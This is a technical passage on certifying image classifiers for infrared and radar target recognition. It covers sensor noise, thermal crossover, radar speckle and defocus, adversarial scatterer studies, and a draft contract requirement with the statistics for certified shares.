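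Such stripes affect networks. *SCTransNet* (2024) shows two infrared pictures with real stripe noise, in which several small-target networks missed targets or reported false ones. In veriFIRE, a faulty bright pixel could look like a new fire, because software aligns the earlier frame with the current one. If the aircraft has moved between frames, the pixel appears in a different place in each aligned frame.

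The interval widths must come from measurements of the particular sensor. After correction, the medical instrument in *Development and Performance of an Instrumentation Laboratory for Infrared Medical Imaging* (2026) had a pixel-to-pixel spread of at most 0.045 degrees. The low-cost drone camera that Oz and colleagues used was off by 0.27 to 0.54 degrees on average, even with their improved method. The drone camera's figure also includes errors common to all pixels. A certificate must use the largest error, not a spread or an average.

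### Noise

Oz and colleagues describe the main noise in uncooled cameras as roughly Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. A bell curve has no largest value, so any cut-off leaves some frames outside the certificate. With a limit of four standard deviations, about 4% of 625-pixel crops would contain at least one pixel beyond it, if the noise were independent between pixels. A buyer who wants to know how often noise causes a missed target can find out more directly from repeated tests with random noise than from a proof over a range.

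Certificates against bounded noise exist for ordinary cameras. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified a network against noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and some combinations. The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They avoided nearly 60% of the verifier calls because a proof for one range covers every smaller range inside it. For infrared, *WiSE-OD* (2025) measures how noise and several kinds of blur reduce the accuracy of object detectors, but it tests selected severities and does not certify a whole range.

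### Absorption and automatic contrast

Air absorbs some of the heat radiation on its way to the sensor and adds radiation of its own. If a share q of the radiation gets through, the new pixel value is

x′ = qx + (1 − q)A,

where A is the value for air at its own temperature. This is the haze formula with q = 1 − ε, so it fits into the same exact layer and has the same weakness when parts of the scene lie at different distances.

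For a distant fire, the blur property already covers part of this effect. Air that lets through 70% of the radiation reduces the fire's apparent intensity from I to 0.7I, which the certificate covers as long as 0.7I is at least I₀. The change in the background would still need the formula above.

These formulas apply to raw sensor readings, but many cameras process the image before it is stored. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, examined public infrared drone datasets and found that most of the cameras adjust contrast automatically for each frame. Suppose a camera maps the coldest point in view to 0 and the hottest to 1. In a scene from 20 to 30 degrees, a truck at 28 degrees and grass at 25 degrees get the values 0.8 and 0.5. If a flare at 120 degrees enters the view, these values drop to 0.08 and 0.05.

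A developer could include this simple scaling in the transformation. But cameras more often use histogram equalization, which reassigns brightness according to how many pixels have each value, and some also sharpen individual parts of the picture. Lenhard and colleagues point out that the original signal is usually impossible to recover afterwards without the camera's settings. *The Heat Is On* reports that even natural heat sources can disturb equalization and calibration in ways that mislead obstacle avoidance. A classifier that works on calibrated readings from before this stage is much simpler to certify.

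### When target and background swap brightness

A parked vehicle and the ground around it warm up and cool down at different speeds. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Battlefield Weather Effects*, metal targets usually look colder than their background at night and hotter in sunshine. In between, the two reach the same apparent temperature, called thermal crossover, and the target disappears from the infrared image.

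The contrast formula for optical images, 0.5 + c(x − 0.5), cannot represent the swap if c is positive. If a truck has the value 0.6 and the grass 0.5, c = 0.5 moves the truck to 0.55, but no positive c makes it darker than the grass. Making c negative would darken the truck enough, but it would also invert everything else in the picture.

A better formula adds the same amount β to every pixel of the truck and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. At β = −0.1 the truck matches the grass, and at β = −0.2 it is as much darker than the grass as it was originally brighter. The formula is linear in β, like the planted fire in veriFIRE, so a single layer is enough once someone has marked the truck's pixels.

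The proof must still leave out values of β around −0.1, where the target is invisible and no classifier can recognise it. A classifier that happened to give the right answer there would presumably give the same answer for empty grass. A developer could certify β from −0.2 to −0.15 and from −0.05 to 0 separately, and the requirement would have to allow failures in between.

The length of such a gap varies widely. The Army manual gives a few seconds in bright sunshine and several minutes under cloud. For the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Felton, Gurton and colleagues (2009) imaged two military vehicles every ten minutes for three days from a tower half a kilometre away. *Comparison of the Inversion Periods for Polarimetric and Conventional Long-wave IR* concludes that typical crossovers can affect contrast for up to two hours. The manual counts only the time when the target is undetectable,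 which may explain the difference. In the study, light rain also evened out the apparent temperatures, and thick fog removed all contrast for more than two hours one morning.

The best drone detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed over 40% of the drones overall, and it failed more often under thermal crossover. A detector can also lose a person who stands in front of a warm surface, according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026).

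A single β is still too simple for most vehicles. On 13 May, one vehicle that Felton and colleagues filmed crossed over with the grass at 07:00, 10:00 and 23:00, but with the trees at 08:00 and 21:00. A recently driven vehicle also has a hot engine in a cooler body. Separate parameters for the engine, body, grass and trees would keep the formula linear, but the blur results show that extra parameters quickly make a proof harder.

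Natural backgrounds change in ways that are hard to put into a formula. In *Diurnal Variation of Desert Midwave Infrared Images*, Constantikes, Thomas and Claussen recorded a desert about every six minutes for up to 48 hours. Reflected sunlight made the plants appear warmer than the air, and the researchers could not explain an apparently cold band that showed up just after sunrise. A developer would therefore do better to record reference images at many times of day and certify a small range of β around each than to cover a whole day from one image.

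## Viewing angle, speckle and defocus in radar images

A radar supplies its own illumination and works at night and through cloud, so haze and thermal crossover affect it much less than they affect a camera. This makes it attractive for recognising vehicles at long range. But radar echoes combine differently from the light in a photograph, and some transformations that suit photographs produce images that no radar would record.

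### How the image forms

A *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes it receives at many points along the flight path. The delay of an echo gives the range, which is the distance to whatever reflected it. A radar needs a very wide antenna to separate objects that lie side by side at the same range, and combining the echoes simulates one.

Most research uses images from MSTAR, a US military programme that recorded ground vehicles with an airborne radar. The radar had a centre frequency of 9.6 GHz and a bandwidth (the width of the frequency band it uses) of 0.59 GHz, according to *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022). Each image combines echoes from a 2.9° arc around the vehicle, or about 500 m of flight at a distance of 10 km. The resolution is 25 cm along the line of sight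 (the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth) and about 31 cm across it.

To combine the echoes, the processor needs the phase of each one, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, write the phase of an echo from distance R as −4πfR/c, where f is the frequency and c is the speed of light. At 9.6 GHz, the wavelength is 3.1 cm, so moving a reflector 7.8 mm further away lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength and reverses the echo's sign.

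Each pixel is therefore a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, and the classifiers in these studies receive only the magnitude. When two equal reflectors share a pixel, their echoes can add up to twice the magnitude of one or cancel completely, whereas light from two lamps always adds up.

### Turning the picture and turning the vehicle

The rows and columns of a radar image correspond to range and cross-range (the direction across the line of sight). A vehicle's shadow is the ground it hides from the radar, so the shadow always extends away from the radar. Rotating the stored image by 30° also rotates the shadow, to a direction it never has in a real image. If the vehicle itself turns by 30°, the shadow keeps its direction but changes its outline, and different surfaces face the radar.

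Much smaller turns can also change the image. A straight metal edge 3 m long returns a strong echo only within about 0.3° of the perpendicular (the wavelength divided by twice the edge's length). The edge appears as a bright line if the 2.9° arc includes the perpendicular, so turning the vehicle by 3° can remove the line. Two equal reflectors 15 cm apart across the line of sight fall in the same pixel. A 3° turn changes the difference between their distances by 7.8 mm, which can reduce their combined echo from twice that of a single reflector to almost nothing.

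DeepG or Super-DeepG could certify a stored radar image against rotations of up to 3° either way, but the certificate would not apply to a vehicle that turns by 3°. Image shifts are still realistic, because a detector may crop the image slightly off centre.

### The MSTAR test conditions

MSTAR contains ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The pictures measure 128 by 128 pixels and show each vehicle from all sides, at steps of about 1°. In the standard operating conditions, developers train a classifier on pictures taken at a depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down from the horizontal) of 17° and test it at 15°. Peng and colleagues trained eight networks this way on 2,747 pictures and tested them on 2,425. Accuracy ranged from 96.3% to 98.1%, and a network with 0.3 million parameters did as well as one with 129 million.

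These conditions are easy because the training and test images of each vehicle type show the same individual vehicle, and its shadow hardly changes. On level ground, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan δ at depression angle δ, which gives the following lengths for a height of 2.5 m.

| Depression angle | Use | Types of vehicle | Length of shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | Training | 10 | 8.2 m |
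| 15° | Standard test | 10 | 9.3 m |
| 30° | Extended test | 3 | 4.3 m |
| 45° | Extended test | 3 | 2.5 m |

The extended operating conditions include these steeper angles, other versions of the same vehicle, articulation (such as a turned turret) and partial concealment. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) also lists artificial tests in which noise, concealment or resolution changes in five steps, for example from 10% to 50% of the target concealed.

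There is no single figure for how much accuracy falls from standard to extended conditions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf count more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, so most published results cannot be compared directly. A buyer should therefore ask for the accuracy at each depression angle and for each vehicle version, rather than rely on the 98%.

They also point out that the backgrounds in MSTAR are so strongly correlated that classifiers can achieve high recognition rates with the target removed. A certificate for such a classifier might hold only because the predicted label depends on the field where the vehicle stood. A developer can check for this by removing the vehicle from each picture and running the classifier again.

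### Calibration gain

If the radar's calibration is off, every magnitude in the picture is too large or too small by the same factor. Goodwin and colleagues convert the magnitude m of each pixel to decibels before classification:

x = (20 log₁₀ m + 40)/50.

The constants put most values between −1 and 1. A gain error of g decibels adds g to 20 log₁₀ m, so it shifts every pixel by g/50.

A bright pixel with a magnitude of 0.05 is at −26 decibels, and a dark one with a magnitude of 0.002 is at −54 decibels. The formula converts these to 0.28 and −0.28. A gain error of 1.5 decibels multiplies both magnitudes by 1.19, giving 0.0594 and 0.00238. This raises both converted values by 1.5/50 = 0.03, to 0.31 and −0.25.

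Certifying the classifier for gain errors of up to 1.5 decibels either way requires one parameter between −0.03 and 0.03, which an exact layer can add to every pixel. Li and colleagues' smoothing certificate for brightness and contrast also covers this shift. A uniform shift is physically accurate here, unlike in photographs, as long as the error affects the whole picture equally.

This rule doesn't hold for a weaker transmitter, which lowers the echoes but not the noise in the receiver. The vehicle gets darker, while the shadow, which is mostly noise, stays about the same. An antenna that points slightly off target causes an error that varies across the image. In decibels, this gradual change is roughly a constant plus two slopes, so the layer would need three inputs.

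Peng and colleagues scale each picture to values between 0 and 1. If the brightest pixel sets that scale, a gain error cancels out and needs no certificate. But one new reflector four times as strong as the brightest point on the vehicle would then reduce all the other pixels to a quarter of their values, much as a flare does in an infrared camera with automatic contrast.

### Speckle

A field of grass looks grainy in a radar picture even if all of it reflects about equally. Each pixel covers many blades and stones, and their echoes reinforce each other in one pixel and nearly cancel in the next. This pattern, called speckle, multiplies each pixel's power by a random factor, which follows an exponential distribution for a surface with many small reflectors.

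In decibels, the speckle factor becomes an added term with a standard deviation of 5.6 decibels, or 0.11 on Goodwin and colleagues' scale. About 1% of pixels are more than 20 decibels below the average, and there is no lower limit because the echoes in a pixel can cancel completely.

Speckle has too many parameters for a proof that covers a whole range of parameter values. MSTAR processing enlarges a grid of 85 by 85 values to 128 by 128 pixels, so each image contains about 7,200 independent speckle values. If the proof instead let each pixel vary enough to cover its speckle, it would also have to cover images in which the vehicle is no longer visible.

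Smoothing with random pixel noise does not help either. Imaging the scene again from a clearly different direction replaces the speckle in the reference image with a new pattern. If the whole picture showed grass, the Euclidean distance between the two patterns would be about 0.11 × √2 × 128 = 20. By the smoothing formula, certifying that radius with a majority share of 0.99 requires noise with a standard deviation of 8.6 in every pixel. Since most pixel values lie between −1 and 1, such noise would hide the picture's content.

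Repeated tests are more informative, as with noise in infrared cameras. A developer can estimate the underlying brightness of a scene, multiply it by thousands of random speckle patterns and count the errors. If 3,000 patterns produce no error, the failure rate for that scene is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Multiplying the recorded picture instead would make it too grainy, because it already contains speckle.

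### Defocus

The processor needs the aircraft's distance from the scene to within a few millimetres along the whole path. If the recorded path is slightly wrong, the processor sums the echoes with the wrong phases. A constant error does not change the image's magnitudes, and an error that grows steadily along the path only shifts the image sideways. An error that curves, for example because the aircraft drifted outwards at both ends of the path, blurs the image across the line of sight.

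Suppose a radar combines only three echoes, from the start, middle and end of the path. For a single reflector, each echo contributes 1/3 to the reflector's pixel, so they sum to 1. In the pixels on either side, the three contributions are a third of a cycle apart and cancel. Now suppose the aircraft was 3.9 mm further away at both ends than recorded. The outer two echoes are then a quarter of a cycle late, and the reflector's pixel falls to |1 − 2i|/3 = 0.75, where i is the imaginary unit. The pixels on either side rise from 0 to 0.47. If the error is 7.8 mm, the centre falls to 0.33 and the neighbours rise to 0.67, so the single reflector appears as two points.

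The blur kernels used for photographs cannot reproduce radar defocus. If two reflectors each contribute a magnitude of 0.3 to the pixel between them, a kernel adds these to get 0.6, but the true magnitude can be anything from 0 to 0.6 depending on the phases. The developer therefore needs the complex image to simulate defocus. MSTAR's files contain it, but a buyer whose radar stores only magnitudes cannot build this perturbation set.

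DeepG's approach should carry over well if the developer has the complex image. A simple curved error has one parameter, the phase error q at the ends of the path. To compute every pixel's magnitude at any sampled q, the developer can convert the image back into its echoes, shift each echo's phase by the error for its position, and form the image again. A Lipschitz constant is also easy to find, because an echo's contribution to a pixel changes by at most its own size per radian of phase error. In the example with three echoes, the two outer ones contribute 1/3 each, so no pixel can change by more than 2/3 per radian. The developer can then give a standard verifier linear bounds that include the corresponding margin.

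Converting to decibels complicates this slightly, because the logarithm is infinitely steep at zero. Raising all values below −90 decibels to −90, which is −1 on Goodwin and colleagues' scale, limits the slope. More complicated path errors need more parameters and therefore many more sections. Radar processors usually estimate and remove most of the error, so the range has to cover only what remains, which the manufacturer would have to measure.

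### Extra reflectors

A toolbox on the hull or a bent plate can add a bright point to the picture. The *scattering-centre model* describes a target as a sum of such points. At frequency f and viewing angle φ, Peng and colleagues write the echo of one point as

E = A · (i f/f_c)^α · exp(−i (4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)) · sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)) · exp(−2πfγ sin φ),

where f_c is the centre frequency and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. The exponential with x and y gives the phase that follows from the point's position. The sinc factor makes long edges bright only near the perpendicular. Peng and colleagues searched for settings of the seven parameters that cause errors, within these limits:

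| Parameter | Meaning | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strength | 0 to 10, and no brighter than the target's brightest point |
| x, y | Position | Anywhere in the central 88 by 88 pixels |
| α | How the echo depends on frequency, which differs between shapes | −1 to 1 |
| L | Length | 0 to 5 pixels, or about 1 m |
| φ̄ | Orientation of a long reflector | Within the 2.9° arc |
| γ | How quickly a small reflector fades with angle | 0 to 2, after scaling |

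The test used 1,000 pictures that all eight networks had labelled correctly. With one extra reflector, the networks mislabelled 53.7% of the pictures on average. Two reflectors raised this to 77.1% and three to 87.2%. So on average, no verifier could correctly certify more than 46.3% of these pictures against one reflector within these limits.

*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same numerical limits but keeps every reflector on the vehicle, because a reflector in the shadow would receive hardly any signal. When other researchers later tested this version, an undefended network's accuracy fell to 59% with one reflector, 34% with two and 31% with three.

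veriFIRE likewise adds a computed fire patch to a recorded background. But Peng and colleagues add the reflector's magnitude to the picture's magnitude, whereas real echoes add as complex numbers. A reflector of magnitude 0.4 on a pixel of 0.5 can produce any value from 0.1 to 0.9, but adding magnitudes gives only 0.9. Certification would require adding the complex values before taking the magnitude. Splitting the range of seven parameters would also take far more computation than splitting that of the four in veriFIRE, where most queries remained undecided.

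### A change of viewing angle

The scattering-centre model could in principle also represent a turning vehicle. A developer would fit a few dozen points to a recorded picture, rotate them all by the same angle and compute the new picture. The formula is smooth in the angle, so it allows linear bounds with a margin. But the model does not account for one part of the vehicle hiding another, and it does not produce the shadow, the dark area that returns no echo. It may describe the bright points over a degree or two. A useful range of viewing angles requires a simulator that traces the radar waves over a three-dimensional model of the vehicle.

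The SAMPLE collection (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs each measured image with a simulated one. The pairs do not match perfectly, which *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) attributes to limits in the electromagnetic calculation, the data processing and the imaging algorithm.

One of their results gives indirect evidence of how much this matters to a network. They computed small pixel changes meant to fool one network and tried them on eleven others trained on measured pictures. The best method succeeded about 80% of the time when the first network was also trained on measured pictures, but only about 40% when it was trained on simulated ones. This suggests that networks trained on simulated pictures rely partly on different details. These rates are a reason to distrust a certificate that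 covers only simulated views, though they do not measure how many vehicles a classifier would mislabel. A developer can use pairs like those in SAMPLE to measure the modelling error pixel by pixel and widen the bounds to match.

*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that takes an MSTAR picture and produces the vehicle as it might look from another direction and elevation. The system classifies several generated views and takes the majority label. On pictures with three extra reflectors like those of Ye and colleagues, using ten views raised accuracy from 31% to 86%. On unaltered pictures, ten views reached 94.7%, compared with 90.0% for the classifier alone and 99.5% for smoothing with very weak pixel noise.

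Brignac and colleagues do not provide certificates. To do so, they would need to prove that a small change in the input changes the generator's views only slightly, which they leave to future work. They also tested only attacks that did not take the generator into account, and an attacker who knew about it might do much better. They aimed to generate images that resemble the training data and did not try to model the physics of the radar closely.

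The ordinary smoothing in their comparison allows certificates, but only for tiny changes to the image. Accuracy was still high at a noise level of 0.002 per pixel but fell to 29% at 0.01. At 0.002, a majority share of 0.99 gives a certified Euclidean distance of 0.0047, which is little more than one brightness step out of 255 in a single pixel if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training the classifier on noisy pictures would probably improve this.

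Ten searches, six on arXiv and four on the open web, found no certified or formally verified classifier for radar images. They covered randomized smoothing, formal verification, interval bounds and Lipschitz limits, and included automotive radar. They did not cover the libraries of the engineering societies IEEE and SPIE directly, so a result may exist there. The closest work is *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which builds on certified smoothing for networks that identify a radio signal's modulation. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) lists certified defences among the advances that aerial and satellite image classifiers still need.

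## Writing a perturbation set into a requirement

A contract has to specify the images, the formula and the range, which the researchers in these cases could mostly choose for themselves. The table compares how each case settled them. The certified shares come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Case | Source of the range | Who vouches for the formula | Certificate | Certified share | Main modelling error |
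|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10°, linear bounds | Earlier research tests | Standard geometry, no check against a camera | Deterministic | 65 of 100 | Black corners, softened detail |
| Uniform haze | Search over all densities | Researchers, who call it a simplification | Deterministic | A limit for each picture, no share | Same haze at every distance |
| Nine-pixel camera shake at 0° | Researchers' choice | Researchers | Deterministic | 19 of 50 | A faded blur is not a shorter movement |
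| Weather and blur, learned generator | Distances measured on held-out pairs | Error on test pairs | Probabilistic | At most 55.6%, from attacks | Distance of about 3.9 from the real picture |
| Runway, 1° turn or 10 cm movement | Researchers' choice | Projective geometry | Deterministic | 1% or 16% | Lens distortion, objects above the ground |
| Infrared sensor blur | Production tolerances, sensor limits, random tests | Sensor manufacturer, with laboratory measurements | Deterministic for an imitation of the formula | 548 of 2,011 | Imitation error, estimated from samples |
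| Radar | None yet | Known physics for gain and defocus | None found | None | Small for gain, large for viewing angle |

Cohen and colleagues reused the test procedures of earlier papers so that readers could compare the results. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand and colleagues picked focal lengths for the competition networks that made the same angles reasonable for each image collection. These choices suit research, but a buyer can't use them to find out how far a camera tilts in service.

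The infrared case comes closest to what a buyer needs, but Refaeli and colleagues keep its blur range confidential. Without that range, a buyer cannot tell whether a certificate covers the sensors on order, so the contract would have to give the buyer access to the range.

### A draft requirement

The following draft is for an electro-optical classifier that names vehicles in colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The numbers are examples.

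1. Reference images: The buyer selects 1,000 images, each from a different recording, and keeps them out of the supplier's hands until training has ended. The target is at least 24 pixels high. The blur variance is 1.0, measured to within 0.2, and the buyer states the camera's tilt for each image.
2. Transformation: A program supplied by the buyer, identified by its version and checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), produces the altered images. It blurs the raw sensor values, rotates the result with bilinear interpolation, fills the corners from the recorded surroundings, and then adds a brightness offset.
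3. Ranges: The camera's tilt is between −5° and 5° from level, the total blur variance is at most 4, and the brightness offset is between −0.1 and 0.1. The proof covers all combinations.
4. Proof: For each image, the supplier proves that the correct class has the highest score over the whole range. An image with a counterexample or an undecided proof counts as uncertified.
5. Certified share: The supplier certifies at least 626 of the 1,000 images.
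6. Delivered weights: The proofs apply to the exact network file that the supplier delivers, identified by its checksum, and to the number format in which it runs. If the supplier retrains the network, it repeats the proofs.
7. Check against the camera: For 100 certified scenes, the buyer records the target again with the camera tilted and defocused within the ranges. The classifier labels all 100 pictures correctly.

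Clause 2 names a program because a description in words leaves too much open. A program may place the centre of an image n pixels wide at n/2 or at (n − 1)/2, depending on how it numbers its pixels. If the buyer's and supplier's centres differ by this half pixel both horizontally and vertically, their images are 0.06 pixels apart after a 5° rotation. Where neighbouring pixels differ by 0.3, this changes a pixel's value by about 0.019, or almost five steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Durand and colleagues list half-pixel corrections among the changes they made to PWL.

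Clause 4 follows from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard on using formal methods, in which a formal method can return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. If the contract didn't mention inconclusive results, a supplier could argue that the 1,251 undecided queries in the infrared case were not failures.

No published deterministic method comes close to meeting this draft. Cohen and colleagues certified only 18 of 100 TinyImageNet pictures, which are much smaller, and did so for rotation alone. A buyer could start with smaller pictures and one condition at a time, or accept probabilistic certificates. If the buyer accepts probabilistic certificates, clause 6 would also have to specify the random sampling that the system performs in use, because the certificate applies to the majority label.

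### Absolute limits and relative proofs

An engineer would state the blur limit as a property of the camera, such as a total variance of at most 4, where variance is the square of the bell curve's standard deviation in pixels. The proof, however, covers the blur that the program adds to the reference image. Variances add when one bell-curve blur follows another, so a reference image that already has a variance of 1 needs an added variance of 3 to reach the limit.

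The added blur is easy to get wrong if the contract gives standard deviations, because blurs combine by adding their variances. If the reference image has a blur of 1 pixel and the limit is 2 pixels, the added blur has to be √3 ≈ 1.73 pixels. A supplier who added 1 pixel would reach a total of only 1.41 pixels.

Li and colleagues call transformations that combine in this way "resolvable", and they also count brightness, contrast and shifts as resolvable. Rotation is not exactly resolvable, because of interpolation, but the angles still add. For a reference image tilted 2°, the range in clause 3 becomes −7° to 3°.

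The measured blur variance is also uncertain. If it is 1.0 ± 0.2, the supplier should certify an added variance of 3.2, so that even an image with a true variance of 0.8 reaches the limit. The proof doesn't cover cameras sharper than the one that took the reference images, so the buyer should record those images with the sharpest unit available.

On a pixel grid, the variances add exactly if the program blurs by diffusion, in which each pixel moves steadily towards the average of its four neighbours. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, diffusion can't change any pixel by more than 2 per unit of variance. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, so a developer could add blur to a tool like Super-DeepG.

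Blurring a stored picture also reduces its noise, but a defocused lens does not, because it spreads the light before the sensor adds noise. If the noise is independent between pixels, a software blur with a variance of 3 reduces the noise to about 16% of its original strength. The program could add a recorded noise pattern after the blur, but the proof would then cover only that pattern.

### Where the range should end

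As with haze, a blur range should end while a person can still recognise the target. A buyer can estimate this point from the Johnson criteria, which the US Army researcher John Johnson published in 1958. He measured the detail observers need by how many pairs of black and white lines they could resolve across the target's smaller dimension. For a 50% chance of success, they need about one pair to detect a target, four to recognise its type (such as a tank or a truck) and 6.4 to identify the model.

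Blur removes fine lines first. For a pattern with f line pairs per pixel, a blur with variance v leaves a fraction

exp(−2π² v f²)

of the contrast. On a target 16 pixels high, four line pairs give f = 0.25. With the limit of v = 4 in the draft, less than 1% of the contrast remains, so the requirement would demand correct labels for vehicles that hardly anyone could recognise. On a target 24 pixels high, 11% remains, and on one 40 pixels high, 45%. The minimum height of 24 pixels in clause 1 assumes that 10% is enough. The real threshold depends on the target's original contrast and on the noise.

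Johnson's figures are for a 50% chance of success. For a 95% chance, observers need about twice as many line pairs, which would raise the minimum height to 48 pixels.

Image analysts also use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which grades a picture from 0 to 9 by the tasks a trained analyst could perform with it. The General Image Quality Equation estimates this grade from ground resolution, edge sharpness and noise. A buyer could calculate the grade along the range and end the range where the grade falls below the level the task requires.

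Haze and lighting have no equally simple rule, but the buyer can show altered pictures to a panel of observers and end the range at the most severe setting where, say, nine out of ten still name the target correctly. This limit is sensible even though a classifier may use details that people miss or fail where they succeed, because beyond it nobody can check whether the classifier's answer is based on the target.

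### Images that the formula misses

Even with the right range, a real picture differs slightly from every picture the program produces. Li and colleagues' margin of 0.05 for additional pixel changes is too small to help much. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, it allows a change of 0.05/√150,528 = 0.00013 per value, or about 0.03 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

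The camera rounds each value to a whole step when it saves the file, and this alone causes a typical error of 0.29 steps, nine times as much. Sensor noise of one step is thirty times as much. Almost every real picture therefore lies outside the certified set, even if the formula is perfect.

A wider margin quickly reduces the share of images that can be certified. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained small networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.0009, which is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On average, only 39% of the images could be certified, even though the proof didn't cover rotation or blur.

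Clause 7 therefore relies on a test. The buyer can tilt the mount and defocus the lens on a test range, photograph the same vehicle again and check whether the label is still correct. If all 100 pictures pass, the buyer can be 95% confident that the classifier would mislabel fewer than 3% of such pictures. A single failure deserves investigation, because it would show that the program omits a relevant effect of the camera.

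### Several conditions at once

For one CIFAR-10 picture, Super-DeepG verified 20 sections of a rotation range in 1.90 seconds, or 0.095 seconds per section. Dividing each of the draft's three conditions into 20 sections gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 boxes to verify. At the same speed, this takes 760 seconds per picture and almost nine days for 1,000 pictures on one GPU. A 224 × 224 picture has 49 times as many pixels as one from CIFAR-10. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, 1,000 pictures of this size take about 430 days on one GPU, or nine days on 49 GPUs.

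That estimate may be too low, because a box with several parameters takes longer to enclose. On MNIST, Cohen and colleagues split shifts in two directions into 100 boxes, which took 1.34 seconds. Each box took about twice as long as a rotation box, although the settings may have differed.

A supplier can save much of this time. Pixel values change linearly with brightness, so dividing the brightness range into two sections might be enough. This would reduce the 8,000 boxes to 800 and the 760 seconds to 76. The supplier can also start with large boxes and split only those where the proof fails.

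The buyer could instead ask for proofs for each pair of conditions, with the third held at its reference value. Three pairs with 400 boxes each take 114 seconds per picture. Such proofs do not cover a camera that is tilted, defocused and overexposed at the same time, and the contract should include this limitation.

### How many images

A simple pass mark is unreliable because the interval around a result of 65 in 100 runs from 55% to 74%. If the contract required 60 certified images out of 100, a classifier with a true certified share of 56% would pass about one time in four.

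To show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 60%, a supplier needs 69 certified images out of 100, or 626 out of 1,000. The larger sample is less likely to reject a classifier whose true share exceeds 60%. A classifier with a true share of 65% would reach 69 out of 100 only 23% of the time, but 626 out of 1,000 about 95% of the time.

These figures assume that the images are independent. A thousand frames from 20 flights cover only 20 combinations of weather, terrain and sensor, and if one frame is certifiable, its neighbours probably are too, so clause 1 requires one image per recording.

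### Retraining and lucky networks

Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the seed, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They tried to certify the same 100 test images for every network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.007.

The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified shares had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars pictures, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the allowed change.

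Le and Cao chose changes for which some proofs succeed and others fail, which is where networks differ most visibly. They tested one small design with ten seeds, and their certificates cover independent pixel changes, so the spread for rotation or blur could be smaller. But a supplier who retrains a classifier to add one vehicle type cannot assume the certified share will stay the same, even if accuracy does.

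A supplier could also train ten networks and deliver the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the network on the test pictures. They split the 100 pictures into halves and compared a network's results on each half. The correlation was at least 96.6% for MNIST but fell as low as 31.1% for the Mars pictures. Part of that drop may be chance, since each half had only 50 pictures.

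The objection matters less for a buyer than for research. A paper is supposed to show that a training method works, but a buyer receives one network, and the proofs apply to that network however the supplier chose it. The supplier only has to choose the network using other pictures, before seeing the buyer's 1,000.

Clause 6 mentions the number format because computers round their calculations. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong. They also cite the 2025 verifier competition, where the same proof could give different results on different hardware. If a supplier verifies a network in 32-bit arithmetic but delivers an 8-bit version, the certificate does not cover the delivered network.

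### The case for sampling

A buyer could replace the proof with a statistical test. Natural conditions are not chosen to make a classifier fail, so how often it fails may matter more than whether it can fail. A proof can fail because of a tenth of a degree of rotation at the edge of the range, which a camera might reach once in ten thousand frames. It also gives no information about the 35% of pictures left uncertified, whereas a sample gives a failure rate for all of them.

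*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal inference, which turns a random sample into a bound on future cases. For a classifier, the tester could record how far the correct class's score leads the others in 459 randomly chosen conditions. If it leads in all of them, the tester can be 99% confident that the classifier fails in at most 1% of conditions, because a classifier that failed more often would have a chance below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%, of passing all 459.

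The number 459 does not depend on the size of the network or the number of conditions that vary. Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks because deterministic verifiers cannot handle networks of that size. If the sample consists of real recordings, no formula for the perturbations is needed, so there is no modelling error.

Random tests also show early when a proof would be a waste of time. Li and colleagues report that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

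The method's main weakness is that the bound holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the sample. An opponent can choose to move at dusk or in haze, and a force may deploy to a region that the recordings don't cover. If the tester draws rotations evenly from −10° to 10°, a failure rate of 1% could also mean that the classifier always fails across 0.2° of that range.

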